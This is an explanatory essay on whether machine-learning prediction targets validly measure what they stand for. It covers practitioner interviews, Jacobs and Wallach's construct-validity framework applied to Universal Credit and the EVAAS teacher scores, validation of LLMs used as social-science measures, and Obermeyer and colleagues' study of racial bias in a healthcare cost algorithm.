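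A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. A school wants to know which of 1,000 students need help, and has two possible targets. The first matches students' real needs in 90% of cases, but a model predicts it correctly only 70% of the time. The second matches real needs in 60% of cases, but a model predicts it correctly 95% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the first model is right about the needs of 660 students. For 630 of them, the target and the prediction are both correct, and for the other 30, the two errors cancel out. The second model is right about only 590 students, but the school would choose it if it compared only how accurately each model predicts its own target.

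Predictability can be a good reason to prefer a target. If an outcome is hard to predict because people recorded it carelessly, a more predictable alternative may also be more valid. But a target can also be easy to predict because the features nearly contain it, as with the kidney markers, and data scientists can't tell these cases apart from a high score alone.

One team did abandon a project over validity. A participant was building a model to find patients in general care who were at risk of coeliac disease, and an early version predicted test results accurately. Then the participant realized that the patients with test results were people who already looked ill to their doctors, but the model was supposed to screen everyone. The team considered several workarounds, found none feasible, and gave up, although the project had strong support and was moving towards completion. The flaw had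 not shown up in any performance figure, and the participant noticed it partly because they happened to read biostatistics. They learned only afterwards of case-control methods, which might have suited the data.

### Can performance standards bend too?

People at DeepNetwork, Passi and Jackson's name for what is almost certainly the same company as DataVector, also relaxed their expectations of performance. The director of data science was disappointed with both models for predicting which customers would cancel a service, since only about 30% of the customers flagged by the better one did cancel. The figures didn't improve, but the disappointment faded as the team came to argue that customers leave for reasons no dataset contains and that some correct predictions were better than none.

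One of the subsidiary's business analysts had expected accuracy of 80% or 90%. Yet when the data scientists presented their results, he and a colleague called them useful within minutes, and accuracy came up only once in an hour. A list of the features that mattered most to the models convinced the analysts, because several of them matched what the business already believed. When one analyst asked why an expected feature was missing from the top ten, the project manager suggested that the business might already be handling that issue so well that the feature no longer predicted cancellations. That could be true, but by this reasoning an expected feature supports the model whether or not it appears on the list.

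Passi and Jackson noticed that staff tended to break disappointing numbers into parts or put them in context, but accept good numbers at face value. This complicates the contrast that Guerdan and colleagues draw. Their participants described their cutoffs to an interviewer, while Passi was present as colleagues decided what to do with a weak result. Someone who sincerely reports a cutoff of 0.7 may still find reasons to continue at 0.65 once a project is well under way. However, the DeepNetwork team relaxed its performance standard for a target that was already clear and well recorded. The team had no easier target to switch to, so the case doesn't show whether it would have changed the target before relaxing that standard.

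Passi and Jackson's study also helps explain which errors a team is likely to catch. They distinguish "algorithmic witnessing", in which data scientists check a model by reproducing its results, from "deliberative accountability", in which people with different expertise assess it together. Reproducing a result can expose a programming mistake, but it can't expose a badly chosen target, because a second analyst using the same labels will get the same answer. The vet and the former teachers could spot bad labels because they knew about sick dogs and student essays.

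### Is it prediction or measurement?

The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug offers a broader explanation for the neglect of validity. He argues that people who apply machine learning often recast a measurement problem as a prediction problem, which lets them avoid the hardest part. In his main example, poverty, many poor regions lack recent household surveys, so researchers use data from places that have surveys to train models that estimate poverty from satellite images or phone records. They call this "predicting poverty", although they want to know how poor a region is now. The model predicts the figure that a survey would have produced.

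In one well-known project in Rwanda, researchers predicted an index built from eight questions in a phone survey, such as whether someone owned a refrigerator or a bicycle, whether they had electricity, and how many people lived in the household. The researchers could report how closely their predictions matched the index, but the task as they had defined it didn't include asking whether the index was a good measure of poverty, or good enough to guide policy.

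Mussgnug argues that a good prediction of a good measure isn't necessarily a good measure itself, because the model's errors may be related to poverty. It is therefore not enough for machine-learning specialists to make sure the model predicts the index and for economists to make sure the index measures poverty. For example, if predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with an index, and the index has a correlation of 0.7 with real poverty, the correlation between the predictions and real poverty could be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1. Conversely, in a region where the survey questions are a poor fit, a model that departs from the index may be closer to the truth, but its developers will count the difference as an error.

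Mussgnug would rather treat such a model as a measuring instrument. People set a watch by a more accurate clock, but they say that the watch tells the time, not that it predicts what the clock would show. If it shows the wrong time, they consider the watch wrong. Developers who accepted this view would have to defend their model as a measure of poverty.

The interviews support part of this argument. Guerdan and colleagues found that many of the participants' prediction tasks were measurement tasks, such as scoring the "authenticity" of a student's writing, and that participants relied heavily on predictive performance to evaluate them. But participants also thought about validity, in a practical way and usually without the technical terms, which counts against the idea that recasting the problem makes questions about validity disappear.

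The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Mussgnug looked at what researchers wrote in published papers, while Guerdan and colleagues asked people directly how they knew they had the right target. A data scientist may have doubts about a target, discuss them with a vet or a teacher, and then publish only the AUROC. The interviews suggest that many practitioners can recognize a validity problem, but they can't show how much practitioners think about validity when nobody asks.

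### What happens when teams create their own labels?

Teams that can create their own data would be expected to tinker less if scarce data were the only reason for tinkering. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (Muller, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) studied teams in which experts label records for a model to learn from. These labels are often called the ground truth. The study found three patterns. In principled design, a team writes its guidelines before anyone starts labelling. In iterative design, it revises the guidelines as labelling proceeds. In improvisational design, the work is more open-ended.

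Even people who make labels from scratch don't always settle the definition in advance. Cost is probably one reason. A definition can also be hard to write until someone has seen difficult cases, as happened with diabetes in the veterinary project. *Position* (2026) argues that every ground truth is a human construction, and that experts use their knowledge of a field to construct the truth a model learns rather than simply reading it off the data. For this to work, everyone involved must agree on what they are labelling, why, and how to turn the concept into labels.

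### Does the concept have to come first?

Social scientists usually advise defining the concept first, then deciding how to measure it, and only then collecting data. Guerdan and colleagues object that data scientists can seldom follow this order. They usually have the data already, and they learn what it can support by working with it.

Guerdan and colleagues' main example is preregistration. A researcher who preregisters a study commits to its outcomes and hypotheses before analysing the data, and some people have proposed that data scientists similarly fix their problem formulation before training a model. Guerdan and colleagues compare this to blindfolding the bricoleur. The tutoring team, for example, couldn't have planned to use an early lesson as a proxy for reading ability before learning that it might work. Guerdan and colleagues also doubt that many teams will adopt latent variable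 models, which estimate an unobserved quality from several recorded outcomes. One participant tried such a model for student engagement, but engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features, so the participant went back to a single outcome seen as "hard data".

This is a good argument against requiring everyone to work in the same order, but not against checking the result. A target may be valid or invalid whether someone planned it carefully or found it by accident. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a process that begins with an explicit definition of the concept and includes "interrogation", in which researchers ask whether the measurements are repeatable and correct. A team that arrived at its definition by tinkering can still do the interrogation.

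Tinkering makes a separate check more important. After 20 or 30 rounds of changes, a set of rules for canine diabetes will fit the animals the vet has already examined, partly because the data scientist wrote some of the rules to correct those cases. The error rate among these animals will therefore tend to look too low. For a fairer test, the team could apply the final rules to new records and ask a vet who hadn't helped write them to check the results. The team could then experiment freely and still find out whether the definition works.

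Guerdan and colleagues accept that tinkering needs some discipline. They recommend that teams set a minimum standard for every criterion, including validity, before they start, and abandon a project that can't meet them all. They also suggest testing a model on cases where experts already agree on the answer. These proposals are sensible, but the interviews don't test them. Validity was easy to relax because it had no number attached, and that also makes a minimum hard to write down. For automated essay scoring, they suggest requiring a certain level of agreement with human raters. This would provide a number, but its value as a check on validity would depend on how well the raters judge essays.

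The data scientist on the tutoring platform accepted an imperfect measure of reading because the stakes were low, and said they might have been stricter about something like university admissions. That seems reasonable when the purpose is to find out whether rewritten lessons helped. But Guerdan and colleagues interviewed only data scientists, so the students, patients and pet owners whose records those data scientists used had no chance to say whether they would have set the same standard.

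## How can one tell whether a target measures what it stands for?

The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed checked their targets with whatever was available, such as a vet's opinion or a known prevalence. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, proposed a more systematic approach drawn from psychology, education research and political science. Researchers in these fields have long studied constructs such as intelligence and political ideology, and have developed ways to test whether a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture.

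Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms blamed on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization, the way someone has chosen to measure it. They recommend writing down a measurement model, a statistical statement of how the construct relates to observable data. Doing so forces people to state their assumptions, which they can then test.

### Even height requires assumptions

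Jacobs and Wallach begin with height, which seems to need no theory at all. They treat each reading of a person's height as

measured height = true height + error

True height is a latent variable, meaning that analysts infer it from the readings and never see it directly. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. For example, if single readings are typically off by 1 cm, the mean of 25 is typically off by about 0.2 cm, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings.

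Somebody still has to decide what height means. Shoes and hair don't usually count, but they matter to someone designing a doorway. For a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height.

The errors may also fail to average out. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Catalina Toma and colleagues, who found that both men and women overstate their height on dating sites, men more often and by more. Suppose men add 3 cm on average and women add 1 cm. Anyone who uses the profiles to compare the sexes will overestimate the average difference by 2 cm, and collecting more profiles won't correct this. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether a difference between groups is real or comes from errors that differ between them.

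### Two hidden assumptions about income

Socioeconomic status is a person's social and economic position relative to other people. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers often use income as a proxy. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this involves two separate assumptions:

- socioeconomic status = income
- recorded income = actual income

Together, these two assumptions make status equal to recorded income. A developer who loads a column of incomes and labels it "status" makes both, possibly without noticing.

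The first assumption is one of many possible measurement models. Another is that income equals four times the square of status, so a person with twice the status has four times the income. Income might also vary randomly around status, so two people of equal status can earn different amounts. A model could also include wealth, education and occupation, because an artist with a fortune but hardly any income has a higher status than income alone suggests.

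The second assumption failed in Universal Credit, the monthly benefit that the UK government adjusts according to what claimants earn. The system added up the wages a person received within a one-month window, whose start depended on when the person made the claim. In an example from Human Rights Watch that Jacobs and Wallach quote, someone paid £1,000 a month receives wages on 30 March and 29 April. Both payments can fall in the same window, so the system calculates the person's earnings as £2,000 a month and cuts the benefit. The payment records are accurate, but the system wrongly treats the total paid within a window as a monthly income.

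Another window will contain no wage at all, but the resulting errors in the payments need not cancel out. Suppose a benefit ignores the first £300 of each month's earnings and falls by 60p for every pound above that. A person who earns £1,000 in each of two months loses 60% of £700 twice, or £840 in all. If the system records £2,000 in one month and nothing in the other, the person loses 60% of £1,700, or £1,020. The total income recorded is the same in both cases, but the person loses £180 more in the second because the benefit rule is non-linear, like the reciprocal in Hand's example of the two cars.

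People also have to pay rent in the month when their benefit falls short. Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2020) describes a father of three whose benefit for October 2019 fell by nearly £600 because of the flaw, and who had to borrow from his parents and rely on donated food. In June 2020 an appeal court ordered the government to correct the problem for people with regular monthly salaries. The ruling didn't help people paid weekly, fortnightly or every four weeks.

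### How EVAAS scores teachers

Teacher effectiveness is harder to measure than income. Many US school districts assess it with value-added models, which estimate how much each teacher has contributed to pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach examine one of the most widely used, the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which the software company SAS sells to states and districts.

EVAAS has several versions. In the one for tests that pupils take in consecutive grades, the model for teachers is roughly

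test score = average score + effects of earlier teachers + effect of current teacher + error

If several teachers share a class, the model weights each one's effect by their share of the teaching. SAS gives the example of a pupil, Eric, whose two fifth-grade maths teachers claim 80% and 20% of the responsibility. Suppose the average score is 50, Eric's third-grade teacher has an effect of +2, his fourth-grade teacher has an effect of −1, and his fifth-grade teachers have effects of +3 and −2. His predicted score is 50 + 2 − 1 + (0.8 × 3) − (0.2 × 2) = 53.

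In practice nobody knows the teachers' effects beforehand, so SAS estimates them from the scores of all the pupils over several years. It treats each teacher as average "until the weight of evidence" shows otherwise, which protects teachers with few pupils from extreme scores. Suppose, in a simple model of this kind, that teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and pupils' scores vary around them with a standard deviation of 15. If a class of 25 scores 6 points higher than expected, the model would estimate the teacher's effect at only 3 points. With the same result from 100 pupils, the estimate would be 4.8.

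Jacobs and Wallach spell out what one has to believe to accept the results:

- Pupils' test scores capture everything that makes a teacher effective.
- Apart from the average and random error, a pupil's score in a subject depends only on the pupil's current and earlier teachers.
- A teacher's effectiveness depends on the teacher's effects on all of their pupils.
- Several teachers may share responsibility for a pupil.
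- A teacher may be effective in one subject and ineffective in another.

The last two make the model more flexible, and few people would object to them. The first two are much more doubtful. Critics can object that poverty and home life also affect scores. SAS's partial answer is that each pupil serves as "his or her own control." If poverty lowers a child's scores by the same amount every year, it doesn't affect the child's growth from one year to the next. But SAS limits this argument to influences that persist over time. A child whose family loses its home in fifth grade may fall behind that year, and the model can attribute the drop to the fifth-grade teacher.

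### Would the same teacher get the same score again?

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results when the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test-retest reliability, which people check by repeating the measurement later and comparing the results.

The developers of Universal Credit could easily have run this check by taking someone with a steady salary, moving the start of the one-month window, and seeing whether the measured income stayed the same. With paydays on 30 March and 29 April, a window that starts on 15 March includes one wage, while a window that starts on 30 March includes two. The salary hasn't changed, so the difference must come from the measurement.

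Jacobs and Wallach take their example about teachers from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a respected New York City middle-school teacher with more than 26 years of experience, received 6 points out of 100 from a value-added model one year and 96 the next. A teacher is very unlikely to change that much in a year. Jacobs and Wallach don't say that the model was EVAAS, and one case can't show how often such swings happen.

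Broader evidence on EVAAS comes from Houston, whose school district used it to reward and dismiss teachers. In Kappan in 2017, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Tray Geiger reported an analysis of three years of scores for more than 1,700 Houston teachers. A teacher's scores in different years were moderately correlated, yet more than 65% of teachers had scores that differed by two or more categories from one year to the next, such as from "effective" to "ineffective."

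That figure probably counts teachers who moved two or more categories at least once in the three years. If teachers had been assigned at random to five equally common categories, only 48% would have moved that far between any two given years, and moderately correlated scores should be more stable than random ones. Even then, many teachers' ratings were too unstable to support a decision based on one year's score. Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger also found that EVAAS was about as consistent as other value-added models, so the instability isn't unique to EVAAS.

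Results may be inconsistent because the thing measured has changed, even if the measure is sound. Adults get shorter as they age, for example, and a teacher may have a bad year. A measure can also be reliable, meaning that its results are consistent, and still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always adds 3 kg.

### Does the measure look right, and is anything missing?

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects.

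*Face validity* is whether the results look plausible. People who know the subject check it by looking at a sample of results or at how the results are distributed. Income passes as a rough measure of status because it puts a chief executive above a barista. Clifford's jump from 6 to 96 does not look plausible. Jacobs and Wallach describe face validity as a "sniff test" that is necessary but subjective, and people can easily be satisfied with it too soon. The business analysts relied on face validity alone when they trusted DeepNetwork's cancellation model because its most important features matched what they already believed.

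*Content validity* is whether the measure covers the whole of the construct and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach divide this into three parts.

The part that Jacobs and Wallach call contestedness concerns whether people agree on what the construct means. If they don't, one measure can't capture every meaning, so its makers should at least say which meaning they have chosen. Jacobs and Wallach consider most of their examples relatively uncontested, with the possible exception of how much a patient would benefit from extra care. Teacher effectiveness is probably more contested than they suggest. In *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models*, Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues (2023) quote a 1917 article in which Pittenger distinguished three things one might measure: what pupils achieve, how the teacher teaches, and what training and abilities the teacher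 brings. A district that buys a value-added model has chosen the first, whether or not anyone discussed the other two.

A measure has substantive validity if it includes the observable properties related to the construct, and only those. Analysts check this by comparing a definition of the construct with the measure's inputs. EVAAS uses only test scores, so a teacher who gets a frightened child to speak in class earns no credit unless the child's scores rise.

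Structural validity concerns whether a measure combines its inputs in the right way. EVAAS adds teachers' effects together, and in SAS's worked example a third-grade teacher's effect still counts in full two years later. Simple addition is wrong if what pupils gain from a good teacher fades, or if a good fourth-grade teacher helps most when the third-grade teacher was also good. To check, an analyst could fit a model that lets earlier effects fade and see whether teachers' rankings change.

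### Does it agree with the right things?

A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. Researchers usually check this by correlating the measures. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who received a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. In Houston, Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger found only a weak correlation between teachers' EVAAS scores and supervisors' ratings of lessons they had watched. The two therefore don't measure quite the same thing, but we can't tell from the correlation which is closer to the truth, because supervisors can misjudge a lesson or favour teachers they like.

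Jacobs and Wallach note that a new measure that matches an old one exactly is probably unnecessary, and they recommend investigating any differences between the two. If income and a broader index of status disagree about certain people, and those people turn out to have large savings, then the income measure leaves out wealth.

Agreement between two measures is also weak evidence that they are valid if they share a flaw. Suppose two value-added models use the same tests, and both give higher scores to teachers whose pupils have comfortable homes. Let true effectiveness have a variance of 1, let pupils' homes add a variance of 3 to both scores, and let each model add its own random noise with a variance of 1. If these are unrelated, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, but each will have a correlation of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with true effectiveness. For this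 reason, Jacobs and Wallach want the comparison to use measures that have already been validated. They add that tools for predicting reoffending, such as COMPAS, would probably agree with other tools that also use arrests as a proxy for crime.

A measure has *discriminant validity* if it hasn't accidentally captured some other construct. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a tool for diagnosing depression, which should be distinguishable from a measure of anxiety. To check this, analysts work out how strongly the two constructs should be related and compare that with the data. The expected correlation often isn't zero. Socioeconomic status is related to race in the United States, so a measure of status that had no correlation with race would be suspicious, as would one that was perfectly correlated with gender.

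Two patterns in EVAAS scores concerned Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger. Maths teachers in Houston scored significantly higher than teachers of other subjects. Teachers also tended to score higher in schools with fewer pupils from racial minorities, fewer from poor families, fewer learning English and fewer in special education. Better teachers may work in these schools, but Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger, like Jacobs and Wallach, think it more likely that the scores partly reflect who the pupils are.

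The correlation alone doesn't show whether the school affects a teacher's score. A stronger test would follow teachers who change schools. If their scores rise when they move to a wealthier school and fall when they move to a poorer one, the school is probably affecting the score. The *Kappan* article is openly hostile to EVAAS and states that EVAAS was more biased than other models. The later journal version, *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System*, says only that it was "possibly" more biased.

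### Does it predict anything it wasn't built from?

A measure has *predictive validity* if it is related to other things that the construct should be related to and that were not used to build the measure. For example, taller people tend to weigh more, so a measure of height should help predict weight.

Testing a model on held-out data doesn't show whether its target is valid, because the test uses the same target. The hypothetical firm whose managers overlooked 20 good workers in group B would need a measure that doesn't depend on the managers' judgment, such as whether each worker's customers come back. If the 20 workers keep their customers as well as workers with good ratings do, the firm has reason to doubt the ratings.

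The other variable can be a result of the construct, a cause of it, or another sign of it. Researchers found the problem with using healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs partly by comparing patients' predicted costs with how ill they were.

*Hypothesis validity* is whether a measure supports what researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct. People of lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health, so a measure of status should show this pattern. Income mostly would, but students from wealthy families often have low incomes and good health. Examining such exceptions can reveal what the measure leaves out. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the boundary between hypothesis validity and predictive validity is blurry, and some researchers merge the two.

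They think scores as erratic as those from value-added models are very unlikely to support most interesting hypotheses about teaching. But the Houston data support at least one, that teachers improve with practice, because teachers with less than two years' experience had significantly lower EVAAS scores. Random errors weaken a pattern but don't necessarily hide it when researchers average over hundreds of teachers. The scores can therefore be informative about groups but too unreliable for judging one person.

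This reasoning can become circular. If a measure contradicts a hypothesis, the hypothesis may be wrong rather than the measure, and a researcher who adjusts the measure until the two agree will not discover the error.

### What happens when people use it?

*Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using a measure. Jacobs and Wallach, who take the idea from the psychologist Samuel Messick, ask how using the measurements shapes the world and what world we want to live in. Measurements shouldn't be used in settings where using them would compromise values that people wish to uphold.

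Houston's school district dismissed 221 teachers in 2011 for not contributing enough to pupils' achievement, according to Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger. At the time, it was paying $680,000 a year for EVAAS, a system that scores teachers on that contribution. Test results in many grades and subjects later declined compared with those of similar pupils elsewhere in Texas, teachers sued, and the school board gave up the contract. The decline counts against the claim that using the scores would raise achievement. It doesn't show that the scores were wrong, because a district could measure teachers accurately and still respond badly to the results. Jacobs and Wallach also report that such scores have led schools to manipulate results and teachers to "teach to the test."

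Consequential validity is the most debatable of the seven aspects. If employers do harm by using an accurate medical test to turn people away, many would say that the test is valid but the employers are behaving badly. Jacobs and Wallach, following Messick, answer that measures change how people understand the constructs being measured. Once a district pays teachers for raising test scores, "a good teacher" may come to mean one who raises test scores. Whether or not such effects count as part of validity, somebody has to look at them, and none of the other six checks requires it.

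EVAAS is still in use. According to TIA Texas' *Texas VAM*, the system gives districts in the state's teacher incentive programme the share of each teacher's pupils who met or exceeded expected growth.

### How much does this owe to Passi and Barocas?

Jacobs and Wallach take their framework from measurement theory, including work by Messick and the psychologist Jane Loevinger. The framework draws very little directly on Passi and Barocas, whom Jacobs and Wallach cite once, in their closing discussion, to support the statement that developers widely treat constructs and their measures as the same thing.

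The papers by Passi and Barocas and by Jacobs and Wallach complement each other. Passi and Barocas explain how CarCorp arrived at a credit score above 500 as its measure of a lead's quality, but they offer no procedure for deciding whether that measure was a good one. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* cites both papers and credits Jacobs and Wallach with explaining how a measure can fail to represent its concept.

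CarCorp could have used Jacobs and Wallach's checks. To test reliability, it could have compared the scores of each person whose details arrived from two affiliates. To test convergent validity, it could have used the dealers' decisions it had, which were too few to train a model, but a check needs much less data. With 100 decisions on each side of the 500 cutoff, it could have estimated each side's approval rate to within about ten percentage points and learned whether the rates differed much. The estimates would have been trustworthy only if the dealers who reported their decisions resembled those who didn't.

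### The cost, and the missing pass mark

Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that assessing reliability and validity can take a lot of time, though they don't estimate how much. They argue that skipping the work risks "creating a world that we do not wish to live in." The time needed surely varies: moving the window for Universal Credit might take an afternoon, while following teachers from school to school takes years.

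They also set no score at which a measure becomes valid enough. They call this "a key feature, not a bug," because validity is always a matter of degree and people have to support it with argument. This is right in part, since any single number would hide the difference between a measure that leaves something out and one that captures the wrong thing. But having no threshold is a problem in practice, because Guerdan and colleagues found that teams relaxed validity, which had no number attached, more readily than predictive performance.

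Experts can also weigh the same evidence differently. Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues, who reviewed the validity evidence in 75 articles on value-added models, cite an earlier survey in which specialists from economics, education and quantitative methods differed in how they interpreted the evidence on using these models to evaluate teachers. Their review follows the professional standards for educational testing, which treat validity as a property of a particular interpretation and use of a score, not of the score itself. That narrows the disagreement somewhat, because a noisy score might be good enough for deciding which teachers to offer coaching but far from good enough for dismissing them.

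Another limitation is that Jacobs and Wallach worked with hindsight, after other people had exposed the problems with Universal Credit and value-added models. Their examples show that the seven aspects can organize known failures and that simple checks would have caught some of them, but not how often a team using the framework would find a flaw nobody knew about or raise a false alarm.

### Do researchers carry out these checks?

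Social scientists have begun to use large language models (LLMs) as measuring instruments, for example by asking a model whether a post is offensive and analysing the answers. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) applied the framework to this practice in *Validating LLMs in social science*. They searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025, and found 27 that used an LLM to measure a social concept, which contained 50 measurement tasks in total.

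Researchers checked convergent validity in 38 of the 50 tasks, usually by comparing the model's labels with human ones. They reported only one kind of validation for 28 tasks and none for eight. In 29 tasks, they gave the model only a word or short phrase for the concept, such as "offensive", without defining it. Two people each coded half of the papers, and one then reviewed the other's work, so the counts depend heavily on one person's judgment.

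Many of the comparisons were weak. Eight tasks used labels from an off-the-shelf tool as the standard, and in six of those the researchers hadn't checked that the tool worked for their purpose, so the comparison showed only agreement with an unvalidated measure. Others reported the percentage of agreement, which can be misleading when a category is rare. If 50 of 1,000 posts are offensive, a model that labels every post harmless agrees with a perfect human judge 95% of the time but finds none of the offensive ones. Small samples make rare categories even harder to check. Desai and colleagues mention human labels for only 50 posts out of 68,000. If 2% of the posts belonged to some category, the sample would contain about one of them.

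Human labels can't be a sound standard if the people who made them disagree, so inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different people give the same label, is important. For six tasks, the researchers didn't report how well their labellers agreed. Jacobs and Wallach left inter-rater reliability out of their framework because they thought it less relevant to quantitative methods.

Desai and colleagues illustrate broader checks with a hypothetical study in which an LLM reads survey responses and records whether people feel safe in their neighbourhood. For discriminant validity, the researchers could give it complaints unrelated to safety and check whether it wrongly marks them as fear. For predictive validity, they could compare its labels with the presence of working street lamps. For content validity, they would have to decide whether safety includes traffic and missing pavements or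 only crime. The list of checks covers six of the seven aspects and omits consequential validity, perhaps because mislabelling a survey response rarely has serious consequences for anyone.

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found even less encouraging results in research on language processing, though it drew on older work in measurement theory and not on Jacobs and Wallach. Of 17 influential papers that measure social concepts from text, 11 fully demonstrated reliability, one fully demonstrated convergent validity, and none fully demonstrated discriminant validity. The figure for convergent validity is lower than Desai and colleagues' 38 out of 50 partly because the definitions differ. Li and colleagues required agreement with an independent, established measure, while Desai and colleagues counted any comparison with a standard, including weak ones.

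Li and colleagues also tried some of the checks on a measure of gratitude in online comments. The measure was reliable, in that eight slightly different versions of it agreed well with one another. But a comment's topic alone explained 78% of the variation in the gratitude score, which they took as a sign that the measure was largely picking up topic. That conclusion is doubtful, because they derived the topics from the words in the comments, and the high-scoring comments included "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!" Such words are the best evidence of gratitude, but they probably also helped to define the topics. Before running such a test, researchers have to define gratitude clearly enough to decide which words belong to the concept and which are a distraction.

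## How much does a different target change who is selected?

A flaw in a target matters little if a better target would select the same people. One way to check is to train models on several targets and compare whom they select. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* for a commercial algorithm that US health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. They had the algorithm's inputs, target and predictions, along with data on what later happened to the people it scored, a combination outside researchers seldom get to see.

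The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex health problems more attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems try to give them to the patients who need them most. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to produce a risk score for the next year. It didn't use race. Its target was the patient's total medical spending.

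The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

### Same score, different health

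At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality. The programme might have distorted these comparisons by improving the health of people with high scores, but the researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

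If the places were meant for the sickest people, too few of the patients above the cutoff were Black. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the patients above the cutoff, but they were also sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions each against 1.2 for White patients. A simpler audit could easily have missed the problem, because anyone who compared only selection rates might have thought that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

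Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to estimate how much too low the share of Black patients above the cutoff was. They took a White patient just above the cutoff and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

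A hospital shouldn't expect to reach 46.5% by changing the target, although the paper's abstract presents that figure as the result of remedying the disparity. The simulation used conditions recorded during the year being predicted, which aren't available when a model makes its prediction. It also replaced White patients only with Black patients, so a very ill White patient below the cutoff never gained a place. The researchers' experiments with real models, described below, are a better guide, and the highest share in the main comparison was 26.7%.

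### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

A model is calibrated if its predictions match what happens on average. Among patients with a predicted cost of $5,000, for instance, the average cost should be about $5,000. Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether patients with the same score had the same average outcome regardless of race. If *R* is the risk score and *Y* is the outcome, this means

average *Y* for Black patients with score *R* = average *Y* for White patients with score *R*

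Black and White patients with similar algorithm scores had similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. However, the number of chronic conditions differed between Black and White patients with similar scores.

Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients generated less spending than equally sick White patients. They cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions.

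Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of spending a year for people who can easily get care and $2,000 for people who can't. A hospital offers places to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. A patient with easy access to care qualifies with four conditions, but a patient with poor access needs five. This difference remains even if the model predicts every patient's cost exactly.

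Obermeyer and colleagues drew on other research, not the hospital's data, to explain why insured patients with the same illnesses cost different amounts. Poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital's records do show that Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect if they were getting treatment late.

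Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with how ill people were, which is a fairly ordinary test of predictive validity, and cost failed it as a target. The difficulty was that someone first had to decide that the score was supposed to represent illness. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional test of construct or predictive validity would have approved cost, which would be true if the test had compared cost with how much care people use.

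### What changed when the researchers changed the target?

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own. One predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained all three the same way on two-thirds of the data, without using race, and tested them on the remaining third.

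For each model, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predictions. The first three columns of figures below give the share of all patients' costs and conditions that this group accounted for. The last column gives the share of the group who were Black.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
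| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

With 1,000 places, switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions would raise the number of Black patients selected from 141 to 267. The researchers call the three models' performance "notably similar" in comparison. That description fits avoidable costs, where the chronic-conditions model did almost as well as the total-cost model. It slightly overstates the similarity for total costs, because the chronic-conditions model captured about a quarter less of them, so a health system that wanted only to find its most expensive patients would have a reason to keep the old target.

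However, finding expensive patients is a strange goal for this programme even if the aim is to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing the emergencies that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Compared with the total-cost model, the model trained on avoidable cost selected patients with more chronic illness and more of the spending that the programme might prevent, and a larger share of them were Black. A manager could have chosen the avoidable-cost model on financial grounds alone.

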